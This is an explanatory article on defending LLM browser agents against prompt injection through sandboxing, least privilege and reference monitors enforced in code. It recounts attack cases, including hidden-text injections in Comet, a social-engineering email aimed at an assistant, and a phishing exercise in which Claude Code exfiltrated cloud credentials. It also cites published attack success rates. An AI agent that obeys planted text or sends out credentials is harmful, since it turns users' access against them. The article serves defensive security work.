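# Securing LLM browser agents with sandboxing, least privilege and rules enforced in code

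## Browser agents, prompt injection and the classical security principles

A browser agent is a language model connected to tools that read web pages and act on them for a user. The user describes a task in ordinary language, such as booking a flight or copying figures from one site to another, and the agent carries it out by clicking, typing and opening pages. Perplexity announced an AI browser of this kind, Comet, in July 2025, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas that October. Anthropic offers Claude for Chrome, an extension for people's existing browser. Programmers can build their own agents with open-source frameworks such as Browser Use.

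Most of the pages a browser agent reads are written by strangers, and its browser is usually logged in to the user's accounts. Text on a web page can therefore influence what the agent does with the user's access. Many security researchers have concluded that ordinary code outside the model must limit what the agent can do. Most of the ideas they use are about fifty years old and were developed when many people shared one computer.

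### One turn of the loop

A recruiter might ask an agent to read candidates' profiles on a professional networking site and enter them in the company's recruitment database. The agent works in a loop that *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) calls "sense-plan-act". Software captures the page, the model chooses the next action, the agent carries it out, and the loop repeats with the changed page.

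The capture can be a screenshot or text. Raw HTML, the markup language of web pages, is a poor choice of text because there is so much of it. Vardanyan (2025), in *Building Browser Agents*, an account of a year spent running a commercial agent, gives the example of a form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" that takes up more than 100 lines of HTML. Browsers already keep a tidier description of each page for the benefit of screen readers, and an accessibility snapshot is a text outline of the page's elements built from that data. In the snapshot the same field shrinks to a line or so. Without its description attribute, it reads:

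```
ref=39 textbox "Total Weight (kg) Required question" focusable focused required
```

The software numbers the elements as it builds the outline, and this one happens to be 39. To fill the field in, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that cites the number. Vardanyan's example puts a programmer's greeting into the weight field:

```
type({ ref: 39, text: "Hello World!" })
```

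The model's output is only text, and it has no effect until the execution layer, the ordinary code that turns tool calls into browser actions, looks up element 39 in its table and types the words into the matching box. The execution layer then takes a fresh snapshot, and the loop starts again. Other calls in Vardanyan's set click an element, open an address, switch tabs, press a key or upload a file.

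The numbers can become outdated if the page redraws itself between the snapshot and the call. Number 10, which was a "Cancel" button, may now be a "Delete" button. Vardanyan's system stamps each reference with the version of the snapshot it came from, and the execution layer rejects any call whose version is out of date. The code compares two version numbers, so the result doesn't depend on how confident the model is.

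Screenshots work better for pages such as Google Sheets and Figma, which draw much of their content on a canvas that exposes no separate elements for a snapshot to list. But models that work from images often miss small targets, such as the 24-pixel cells of a calendar. Vardanyan therefore uses snapshots by default and screenshots when a snapshot isn't enough. The choice also affects security, because a call that cites an element gives the execution layer the button's label, while a click at coordinates gives it only a point on the screen.

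The agent can send many actions in one call, which cut the number of tool calls from 38 to 10 in Vardanyan's test on a form with 28 fields. It can therefore take many actions before it looks at the page again. The agent also discards each old snapshot and keeps a running log instead. In the recruiter's case, when the agent moves from the profile to the database, the candidate's details survive because the model wrote them into a "memory" field attached to an earlier call, so whatever the candidate wrote reaches the database through the model's own notes.

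### Borrowed authority and prompt injection

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session token, usually in a cookie, and the browser attaches it to later requests to identify the user. An agent in the same browser sends the same tokens. The token doesn't distinguish the recruiter's clicks from the agent's, so the agent can do whatever the recruiter's account can do, such as read and edit candidate records, and perhaps export or delete them. If the company's webmail is open in another tab, the agent can also send mail, even though the task doesn't require it. Mudryi and colleagues list session tokens, login credentials and API keys among the things that make these agents attractive targets, and their tests on Browser Use showed that hostile web content could lead to credential theft.

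Attackers usually compromise a browser agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in content the model reads so that it follows their instructions instead of the user's. Researchers call the injection indirect when the attacker plants the text in a page, an email or a document for the agent to come across. Prompt injection works because the model receives the user's request and the page as one run of text and cannot reliably separate instructions from data. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) compare this to an older problem in conventional computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory. They trace many software vulnerabilities to that mixing.

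Vardanyan recounts how the security team at Brave, which makes a rival browser, demonstrated this in Perplexity's Comet by hiding instructions in a web page, in white text on a white background or in HTML comments. When the user asked only for a summary of the page, Comet went to fetch one-time passwords from the user's email or open banking portals. Software can still read text hidden from people in these ways, because a snapshot lists text whatever its colour and an agent that reads raw HTML also reads the comments.

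Recruiters have already encountered harmless prompt injections. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, suspected that AI tools were writing the LinkedIn messages he received, so he added a line to his profile asking any language model to include a recipe for flan. According to The Daily Dot's *Can't believe this actually works* (2025), he soon received a recruiter's email containing one. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn recruitment spam becomes Olde English prose* describes another user who got recruitment messages in mock Old English, addressed to "My Lord".

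In both cases the damage was a silly message. The recruitment agent could do more harm. A hostile profile might contain text that tells the agent to copy other candidates' records from the database and send them to the profile's author, and the recruiter's open sessions give the agent all the access it would need. A profile can also do harm without containing any instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss it. If a candidate lists a degree they never earned, an agent that does its job perfectly will enter the degree in the database. This is data injection, in which someone plants false data so that the agent's normal work produces the result they want.

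### The confused deputy

Programs misused their authority for other people's benefit long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there ran a compiler from a system directory called SYSX and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in SYSX on which language features people used, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files in that directory. The billing records were in SYSX too. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler held this licence, the operating system opened the file, and the output overwrote the billing records.

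Hardy finds a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler cannot refuse file names in other directories, because people have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse everything in SYSX either, since some users may have a right to write to it. Banning only the billing file leaves the other sensitive files exposed. In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the output was correct until someone added the licence. The trouble was that the compiler "serves two masters". It held authority from both the user and its licence, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given file.

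Tymshare added a way for a program to switch between its two authorities, but soon had applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a resource and grant access to it. A user who wants output in a file gives the compiler a token for that file, so a user without a token for the billing records can't direct output to them.

A browser agent fits the pattern. The recruiter supplies the authority through the open sessions, and text on a page can influence how the agent uses it. The agent's position is worse in one respect, because Hardy's user at least had an account on the machine and a right to run the compiler, whereas the author of a networking profile has no standing in the recruiter's company. Hardy's remark about the licence also applies. A model that obeys text in a profile is merely amusing while it can only draft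 messages, but it becomes dangerous when someone connects it to a logged-in browser, even though the model itself need not have changed.

### Principles from the age of shared computers

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, but it had no system that could safely allow this. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that looked for a solution. Until then, defence had mostly meant putting a barrier around the machine and requiring full clearance for everyone inside it. The panel instead assumed that an attacker already had legitimate access and could write programs. A browser agent that has read a hostile page is in much the same position, because it is already inside the system and has genuine credentials.

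The central idea in the panel's plan is the reference monitor, trusted code that checks every requested action against a policy before the action runs. An everyday example is the part of an operating system that checks a user's permissions when a program tries to open a file. The monitor Anderson describes also checks the kind of access, so permission to read does not include permission to write. He sets three conditions: the monitor must be protected from tampering, it must check every request, even those from the operating system itself, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test. The last condition was the hard one to meet, because operating systems of the period had more than 100,000 instructions, and so much of that code ran with full privileges that the panel thought it practically impossible to validate.

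Three years later, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles that security courses still teach. Five of them apply directly to browser agents.

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task needs. Android applies it by stopping one app from reading another's files. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an agent that a programmer asks to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but should have no access to anything else in GitLab or in the browser session. The paper also notes that least privilege is generally harder to apply to agents than to phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can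 declare the permissions in advance, but a user gives an agent its task in a sentence and may change it in the next one.

Under fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless someone has expressly allowed it. A phone app, for example, can't use the camera until the owner allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965 and later chaired the panel behind Anderson's report. They argue that it makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a list of permitted things will probably make the system refuse something legitimate, and someone will soon complain, whereas an error in a list of forbidden things lets through something that should have been blocked, and normal use may never reveal it.

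Complete mediation requires a check on every request for a protected resource, which corresponds to Anderson's demand that the monitor always run. If a phone's owner withdraws an app's permission to use the phone's location, the app's next request should fail, even if earlier ones succeeded. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

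Economy of mechanism means keeping protection code small and simple. Normal use doesn't reveal a flaw that opens an unwanted access path, because ordinary users never try that path, so people have to find the flaw by reading the code line by line. They can do this for a short routine that compares file permissions, but not for a whole operating system.

Zhang and colleagues describe psychological acceptability as the principle that security should not make legitimate work much harder, because users tend to switch off or avoid whatever gets in their way. For example, a fingerprint reader makes a locked phone almost as convenient as an unlocked one.

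The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a system's security guarantee to hold. On a phone, it includes the core of the operating system but not the torch app, because a bug in that app should affect only the torch. For agents, the important question is whether the model belongs in the trusted base. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that it is a central part of the base in many present systems. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues for taking it out. The paper's trusted base contains the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor, and the model is treated the way an operating system treats any process that might be hostile. The paper concedes that a monitor can enforce a policy perfectly and still permit harm if the policy fails to capture what the user wanted.

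A sandbox limits what a program can reach, and is enforced by the operating system, a virtual machine or the browser. Browsers use one when they confine an advertisement to a frame within a news page. How much a sandbox limits an agent depends largely on what else is inside it. A sandbox around the recruiter's whole browser could keep a hijacked agent away from the files on the laptop, but it would not protect the recruitment database, because the open database session is also inside the sandbox.

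### The same-origin rule

Browsers have their own separation rule, the same-origin policy, which protects a user who is logged in to several sites at once. It stops scripts from one origin reading data that belongs to another, where an origin is the scheme, host name and port of a web address. Suppose the recruitment database is at `https://crm.example.com/candidates`. A script in that page may read `https://crm.example.com/reports`, because the scheme and host are the same and both addresses use the default port. The host name in `https://mail.example.com/inbox` is different, so the browser will not let the script read that page unless the mail site has expressly permitted it. This applies even though one company runs both sites and the recruiter is logged in to both.

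The same-origin policy restricts scripts, but a browser agent reads pages and types into them with the user's access. The recruitment agent copies text from the networking site into the database as part of its task, without any same-origin check.

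## Why the model's judgement is not treated as a security boundary

When the recruitment agent copies a profile into the database, the browser's rules don't apply, so the main safeguard left is the model's judgement about which text to obey. Security engineers use the term "security boundary" only for a check that holds whatever an attacker tries. A bank's login page is meant to be one, because it should keep out anyone without the password, however persuasive they are. Models often ignore hostile text, but there is dispute over whether they do so reliably enough for their judgement to count as a boundary.

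### Vardanyan's argument

Conventional web security uses rules enforced in code, such as the same-origin policy, to keep untrusted content apart. Vardanyan argues that a browser agent working for a recruiter loses this protection once a candidate's profile reaches the model in the same stream of text as the recruiter's request. An attacker may then be able to manipulate the agent with a well-chosen sentence, without finding a bug in the browser.

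Having a second model scan each page makes attacks harder but doesn't create a security boundary, because the second model is vulnerable too. Vardanyan objects that this detector has to read the same hostile page. The attacker can't talk to the detector directly, but can write an injection that looks harmless to it or manipulates it as well. Asking the user to confirm each step also becomes less effective, because people soon approve out of habit.

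Vardanyan therefore wants to move security decisions from the model to the execution layer. If the model tries to click a button labelled "delete", ordinary code checks the label and blocks the click until the user confirms. The check doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so it still applies if a hostile profile has caused the model to treat the deletion as part of the task.

Vardanyan founded FillApp, which makes a browser agent, and so has a commercial interest in how people think such agents should be built. The paper measures how often the agent completes tasks and what those tasks cost. It reports no attack measurements of its own, with or without the constraints. Its security claims, including the judgement that cutting risk by 90% is not enough, rest on reasoning, on demonstrations by others such as Brave, and on operating experience that it describes only in general terms. Other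 researchers have supplied much of the missing evidence.

The paper says early on that sandboxing alone cannot mitigate these vulnerabilities, and later recommends sandboxing. The two statements are compatible because a sandbox limits the consequences of a deception without preventing it. Suppose the recruitment agent runs in a separate browser that isn't logged in to webmail. A hostile profile might still get the model to try to email the candidate list to a stranger, but the webmail site would show only a login page. The recruitment database would remain exposed, because the agent has to be logged in to it.

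### Why SQL injection had a structural fix

Software has confused instructions with data before, and engineers have cured some of those cases. The best known is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Suppose the recruitment system lets staff search by surname, and builds each query by pasting the surname into a line of SQL:

```
SELECT * FROM candidates WHERE surname = 'Jones'
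```

The quotation marks show where the data starts and ends. A search for O'Brien breaks the query because the database reads the apostrophe as the closing mark and parses "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker can cause the same error on purpose by entering text that closes the quotation and then adds commands.

The fix is a prepared statement, which leaves a gap where the surname will go:

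```
SELECT * FROM candidates WHERE surname = ?
```

The program sends this template first and the surname separately. The database has already parsed the command when the surname arrives, so it treats whatever it receives as a surname to look up, even if it looks exactly like SQL. This works without anyone having to recognise a malicious surname.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* why SQL's separation of code from data doesn't carry over to language models. A parser can separate the two in SQL because SQL has a grammar. Natural language has no grammar that marks a sentence as an order to obey or as text to copy, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

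David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, traces the difference between the two attacks to the way models work. A database engine carries out instructions and stores data as separate operations, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. In one of the article's examples, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model has no built-in way to treat that line as data rather than as an instruction.

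Developers can put markers around the profile to label it as data, and train the model to follow them. This makes attacks harder, but the markers are text in the same stream as the profile, and training only makes the model more likely to follow them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that persistent attackers have repeatedly got past such markers.

A perfect separation would also cause problems, because agents sometimes need to follow instructions they find on a page. If the recruitment database says "Enter dates as DD/MM/YYYY", the agent should comply, even though the recruiter never mentioned dates. Someone would still have to decide which instructions on a page are safe to follow. Separation would still leave the agent open to data injection, such as a false degree on a profile.

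David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could fix the compiler's confusion by giving it a separate token for each file, but David C argues that nobody can fix the model's. David C advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and perhaps not using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. OpenAI, which makes one of these browsers, called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025).

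### The limits of detectors

Early injections were often blunt commands, and a filter could look for their wording. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective ones now resemble social engineering, in which a fraudster manipulates someone with a plausible story. In 2025, outside researchers reported an example to OpenAI, an email that looked like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. Among ordinary action items, it told the reader's AI assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a compliance system, and claimed that the assistant had full authorisation to do so. The attack worked half the time in testing.

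A busy manager might have written most of that email. A filter would need information on whether the meeting took place and whether the company has any such compliance system to flag it as malicious. OpenAI compares the problem to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

False alarms are also a problem, because web pages are full of legitimate instructions such as "click here to continue". *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 38,675 pairs of pages. In each pair, one page contained an injection, usually one found on a real website, and the other was the same page without it. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score among the general-purpose models prompted to act as detectors, but it wrongly flagged about 14 to 15% of the clean pages. At that rate, 200 honest profiles would set off about 28 false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only about 4 to 5%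 of clean pages but missed more attacks.

Chen and colleagues also trained two small injection detectors. The text detector flagged between 1.35% and 7.4% of clean pages, depending on the page format, which would give the recruiter between 3 and 15 false alarms. The clean pages were copies of pages that had carried an injection, so the rates on ordinary profiles may differ.

The same study gave models the injections in the middle of a task. Some models that could identify an injection when asked to look for one still obeyed it while doing something else. A model's skill at spotting attacks therefore doesn't show that it will resist them.

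Detectors also do worse against adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that current defences for web agents, including models that check each proposed action, still mostly failed against adaptive attackers.

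Filters also have a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that a filter much faster than the model it guards cannot catch every harmful prompt. Roughly, the attacker locks the request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. The proof constructs a model suited to this trick, so it doesn't show that any particular product is vulnerable. But the theorem concerns fast filters, and companies generally want their detectors to be small and fast because they have to run on every page.

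### When the instruction comes from the user

Many defences compare what the agent is doing with what the user wanted, which doesn't help if the attacker has already fooled the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a controlled exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher at the company sent an employee a phishing email. The email looked like a normal request from a colleague to run something, and the employee pasted the prompt it contained into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

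Most of the prompt read like routine task instructions, but the setup steps included a request to read the file holding the employee's credentials for Amazon's cloud service, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Moving private data to someone not entitled to it is called exfiltration, and Claude completed it in 24 of 25 runs of the prompt.

A filter that checks whether the agent's action matches the user's request would have found no mismatch, because the user had typed the request. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given those instructions would have done the same. A check that refused to send credentials to any outside address would have worked, because it applies to the action regardless of who asked for it. The same is true of the two defences that Anthropic says would have held: a network control that blocks the outgoing request, and a file restriction that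 keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach.

The exercise used one prompt and a programming agent, so 24 in 25 isn't an estimate of how often such attacks succeed in general. The same reasoning applies to the recruiter, who might get a friendly message from a supposed colleague with a prompt for "tidying up" the candidate list. This kind of attack also exposes a weakness in defences that label text by its source. As Narisetty and colleagues note, these usually count the user's own words as trusted, so the label is wrong from the start if the user has pasted in someone else's text.

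Anthropic's staff then posted the working prompt on Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. Those agents could now encounter the prompt without an employee pasting it in.

### The model as an untrusted process

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as an operating system treats a possibly hostile program. This position is stronger than Vardanyan's because it doesn't depend on how often models fail, or on any other assumption about their behaviour. If the policy forbids the recruitment agent from exporting records, the reference monitor blocks an export whether the cause was a hostile profile, a misreading of the task, or a goal that the model acquired in training. A deceived model's request for a forbidden export is not a security violation if the monitor stops it. The guarantee would be the same if the company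 replaced the model with another one.

Because the model is not trusted, security depends entirely on the trusted computing base. The monitor in particular must safely handle malformed or unexpected requests. A hijacked model may send such requests, much as a hostile program may send them to an operating system.

The paper rejects using a second, carefully aligned model as the monitor because nobody can say precisely which actions such a model will allow, so nobody can prove that it enforces the policy. Cryptography also leaves an attacker some chance of guessing a key, but that risk is acceptable because cryptographers can put a limit on it, based on problems they have good reason to think are hard. No comparable limit exists for the chance that a cleverly worded page will fool a model.

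Rules in code are also easier to improve without weakening existing protections. If the company discovers that the agent can reach an export page and removes that permission, everything already forbidden stays forbidden, as long as the enforcement works. Retraining a model against one attack doesn't guarantee that it will still resist others. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), compares hoping for a model that is always helpful and harmless to hoping for software with the same qualities, a hope that security engineers stopped relying on long ago.

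### The case for relying on the model

Training makes models much harder to fool. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse, and Anthropic reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded only about 0.1% of the time on one benchmark. Weakening a model's defences because a reference monitor is in place would therefore be a mistake.

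Another objection is that code can't interpret the words that matter most. People want agents to avoid sharing "sensitive" data or taking "harmful" actions, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that no formal policy language can fully capture those ideas. For example, a candidate's employer is public on a networking profile, but sharing the same name from a note about the candidate's secret job search could get them dismissed. A recruiter could distinguish the two cases, and a good model probably could too, but a rule that checks the "employer" field would treat them the same.

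*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026), a position paper led by NVIDIA researchers, shows how a fixed rule can be both too strict and too lax. Its example is a rule that allows a payment only if the recipient's details came from the user. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks a legitimate payment because the account details came from the email or its attachment. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers, the agent may look up the price on the web, where an attacker's page could inflate it. The rule would allow the payment because it checks only the recipient.

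Strict designs also complete fewer tasks. CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, plans from the user's request alone, so text the agent reads later can't alter the plan. Narisetty and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks that includes attacks, no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, whereas an undefended agent completed 84%.

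The loss may be larger in practice. Xiang and colleagues point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or its permissions partway through. Real work often requires such changes, because an agent might find that a service has moved to a new address, or learn which files it needs only after reading an error log.

Xiang and colleagues prefer a plain rule where one is sufficient, but they conclude that some security decisions need a model's understanding. They would never let that model read raw text from a page. It might instead read a structured description of a proposed change to the plan and judge whether the change fits the user's task. Or it could write a check before the agent opens the page. For the recruiter, such a check might accept years of experience only from the field with that label, and only if the value is a number. A paragraph that an attacker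 wrote elsewhere on the profile then could not end up in that entry.

They accept that this gives no absolute guarantee. They note that human assistants also fall for phishing, and argue that a general-purpose agent should aim to remain useful while making successful attacks require substantial resources. This is their real difference with Vardanyan, who wants boundaries that hold regardless of the model. Their standard seems reasonable when a mistake is easy to undo, but much less so when one successful attack would expose every candidate's records. Their argument also concerns fully autonomous agents, so it applies less to an agent that does the same narrow job every day.

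### Combining the model with independent authorisation

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers can use both the model's judgement and rules enforced in code. The model interprets the request, plans the work and flags things that look suspicious, while separate code decides whether to authorise protected actions. In the recruitment agent, the model would identify which line of a profile is the job title, because code does this poorly. Code would check that the text goes only into a candidate record. A detector could still stop the agent when a profile looked hostile, but its approval could not permit an export that the policy forbids.

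Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a compatible view in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey of 128 papers. They argue that defending single components isn't enough, because the risks come from how models and ordinary software work together.

There is little evidence yet on how well authorisation in code withstands adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested these systems mostly on fixed sets of attacks, and that the defences Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well on such tests. In a small test by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions, cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to defeat Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The test used one fairly weak model and one type of adaptive attack, and they acknowledge that little can be concluded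 from it.

The two camps still disagree about who may expand an agent's permissions during a task. Xiang and colleagues would let a model approve a change if the model sees only structured information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that outside content must never expand permissions on its own, and that checking policies written by models is an unsolved problem. The recruitment agent can mostly avoid the question. It uses two sites and fills in one kind of record, so someone at the company can specify what it may do before it reads any profiles.

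## What it means that a 90% reduction in risk is not enough

The recruitment company has to decide how much risk it will accept before it can decide what its agent may do. Vardanyan ends the paper's security chapter with a rule of thumb: "Reducing risk by 90% is insufficient for autonomous systems handling sensitive data." Vardanyan doesn't give a baseline for the 90%, so readers can't work out how much risk would be left.

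Earlier in the paper, Vardanyan calls even a 1% vulnerability rate unacceptable when an agent has a user's full access to banking, email and company systems. If an undefended agent falls for one attack in ten, a 90% reduction is not enough by that standard, because it leaves 1%. If the agent falls for one attack in a thousand, the same reduction leaves one in 10,000, and Vardanyan doesn't explain why that would still be too much. Vardanyan also doesn't specify whether the 1% refers to attacks, pages or users.

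Both figures are close to what real defences have achieved. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% attack success rate for Anthropic's browser extension, against an attacker that adapted and combined known techniques, and describes it as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". Meta's LlamaFirewall, a set of guardrails for agents, cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo tasks from 17.6% to 1.75%, as VentureBeat reported in June 2026. That is almost exactly a 90% reduction. Whether it is enough depends on how many attacks an agent meets and how much damage each could do, which the percentage doesn't measure.

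### From one attack to a year of attacks

People use "risk" for several quantities. Researchers usually publish the share of attack attempts that succeed. A company is more interested in the chance of at least one compromise in a year, or in its expected loss, which also accounts for the damage.

To get from the success rate per attempt to the yearly chance, suppose the agent meets n hostile pages in a year, and each has the same chance p of hijacking it, whatever happened on the others. The agent resists one page with probability 1 − p, and resists all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one page succeeds is therefore:

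1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to an agent that falls for 10% of attacks until a defence cuts that rate by 90%. The page counts are invented for illustration.

| Hostile pages in a year | Yearly chance of compromise at p = 10% | Yearly chance of compromise at p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 18% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 87% |

The defence makes a real difference with 20 hostile pages, but it still leaves an 18% chance each year of losing the candidate database, and few companies would be happy with that. It makes very little difference with 200 pages. To keep the yearly chance under 1% over 200 pages, p would have to be about 1 in 20,000, a 99.95% cut from the original 10%.

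A company can't choose how many hostile pages its agent reads. A candidate can easily add a hostile line to a profile, and some have an obvious motive to do so. If 2% of candidates did, an agent that reads 10,000 profiles a year would encounter 200 hostile ones.

### Adding the damage

Expected loss is the chance of a compromise multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose the database holds records on 50,000 candidates, and a hijacked agent would send everything it can reach to the attacker. The company could use code outside the model to limit the agent to the 500 candidates for that year's vacancies. The next table, also illustrative, gives the expected number of records exposed in a year, assuming that the limit holds and that a repeat attack exposes no new records.

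| | All 50,000 records within reach | Only 500 records within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hostile pages, p = 10% | 43,900 | 440 |
| 20 hostile pages, p = 1% | 9,100 | 90 |
| 200 hostile pages, p = 10% | 50,000 | 500 |
| 200 hostile pages, p = 1% | 43,300 | 430 |

Cutting p by 90% reduces the expected loss by 79% when there are 20 hostile pages, but by only 13% when there are 200. Restricting the agent to 500 records reduces the expected loss by 99% in both cases, and the company doesn't need to know how many attackers there are or how skilled they are to get that reduction.

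The expected loss of 9,100 records is an average of two outcomes. At p = 1% with 20 hostile pages, the company has an 82% chance of losing nothing and an 18% chance of losing all 50,000 records. A better model lowers the chance of a breach, while limiting access reduces the number of records lost in one. The company can do both, and the gains multiply because expected loss is the chance of a breach times its size.

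Anthropic divides the risk of its own agents in the same way, into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It reports that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but the possible damage has grown because people give agents more access. By May 2026, Claude routinely had enough access to take down one of Anthropic's internal services, which the company would have refused to allow a year earlier. Greater access can cancel out the progress on models. If attacks rarely succeed and a company responds to a 90% fall in their success rate by giving the agent access to ten times as much data, its expected loss stays roughly the same.

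### What the published attack rates show

VentureBeat's June report also describes a 98% reduction, much larger than Meta's. Attackers hijacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and on 0.5% with them. The figures come from the model's system card of 28 May 2026, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic had professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, make ten attempts in each of 129 web environments. Without safeguards, they succeeded at least once in 81 environments.

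The safeguards are part of Anthropic's products, not the model. VentureBeat points out that programmers who connect to the model through its API, the interface for other software, don't get these safeguards. If the recruitment company built its own agent that way, the 31.5% would be the more relevant figure until it added its own defences.

Later models did better. The figures below come from the system cards that Anthropic published in July and September 2026. Auto mode, the company's strongest set of safeguards, scans the model's inputs for injections and separately blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

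| Model and test | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | Environments broken without safeguards | Attempts that succeeded with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, July | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Opus 5, July | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Opus 5, September | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, September | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Sonnet 5, September | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |

The July and September tests used different sets of environments, so the two results for Opus 5 don't show that it improved. Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate without safeguards in September, even though Fable 5.1 is the more capable model. Of the 29 successful attacks counted against Fable 5.1, 21 came through older models. Anthropic's system passes requests to these models when a classifier detects a possible cyber or biology risk.

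The Decoder reported these results under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. According to the article, the zero holds only with auto mode switched on. The result is still remarkable. Anthropic also says it checked the successful attacks in the September test and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios.

If the 110 environments were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, an agent with zero failures in the test could still fail in up to 2.7% of such environments, at the 95% confidence level. The September attacks were also not written for the newest models, because Anthropic generated them against Opus 4.7 and reused them on its successors. The rates also leave out data injection, such as a false degree on a profile.

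Figures for newer models come from tests of other kinds of work. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of test cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. The last two figures have margins of error of about four percentage points, so their order could easily be wrong. The average for the benchmark's original 21 models was 34.9%.

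OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. Nearly 3% of indirect injections worked against GPT-6 Sol, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), but that figure comes from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. VentureBeat found in June that the big developers tested different products against different kinds of attack, and that some published no injection rate. A low injection rate from one company may therefore reflect an easier test.

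### Why repeated attempts don't follow the formula

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but the published data contradict this. Anthropic's 0.1% figure for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 comes from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. At that rate, an attacker would have a 9.5% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Anthropic reports 5–6%, even though the attacker could adapt between attempts.

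Rounding could explain much of this gap. A true rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1%, and it gives 5.8% over 100 attempts. But for older models, the gap is far too large for rounding to explain. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. In another test, of Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, while the formula gives almost 100% by then.

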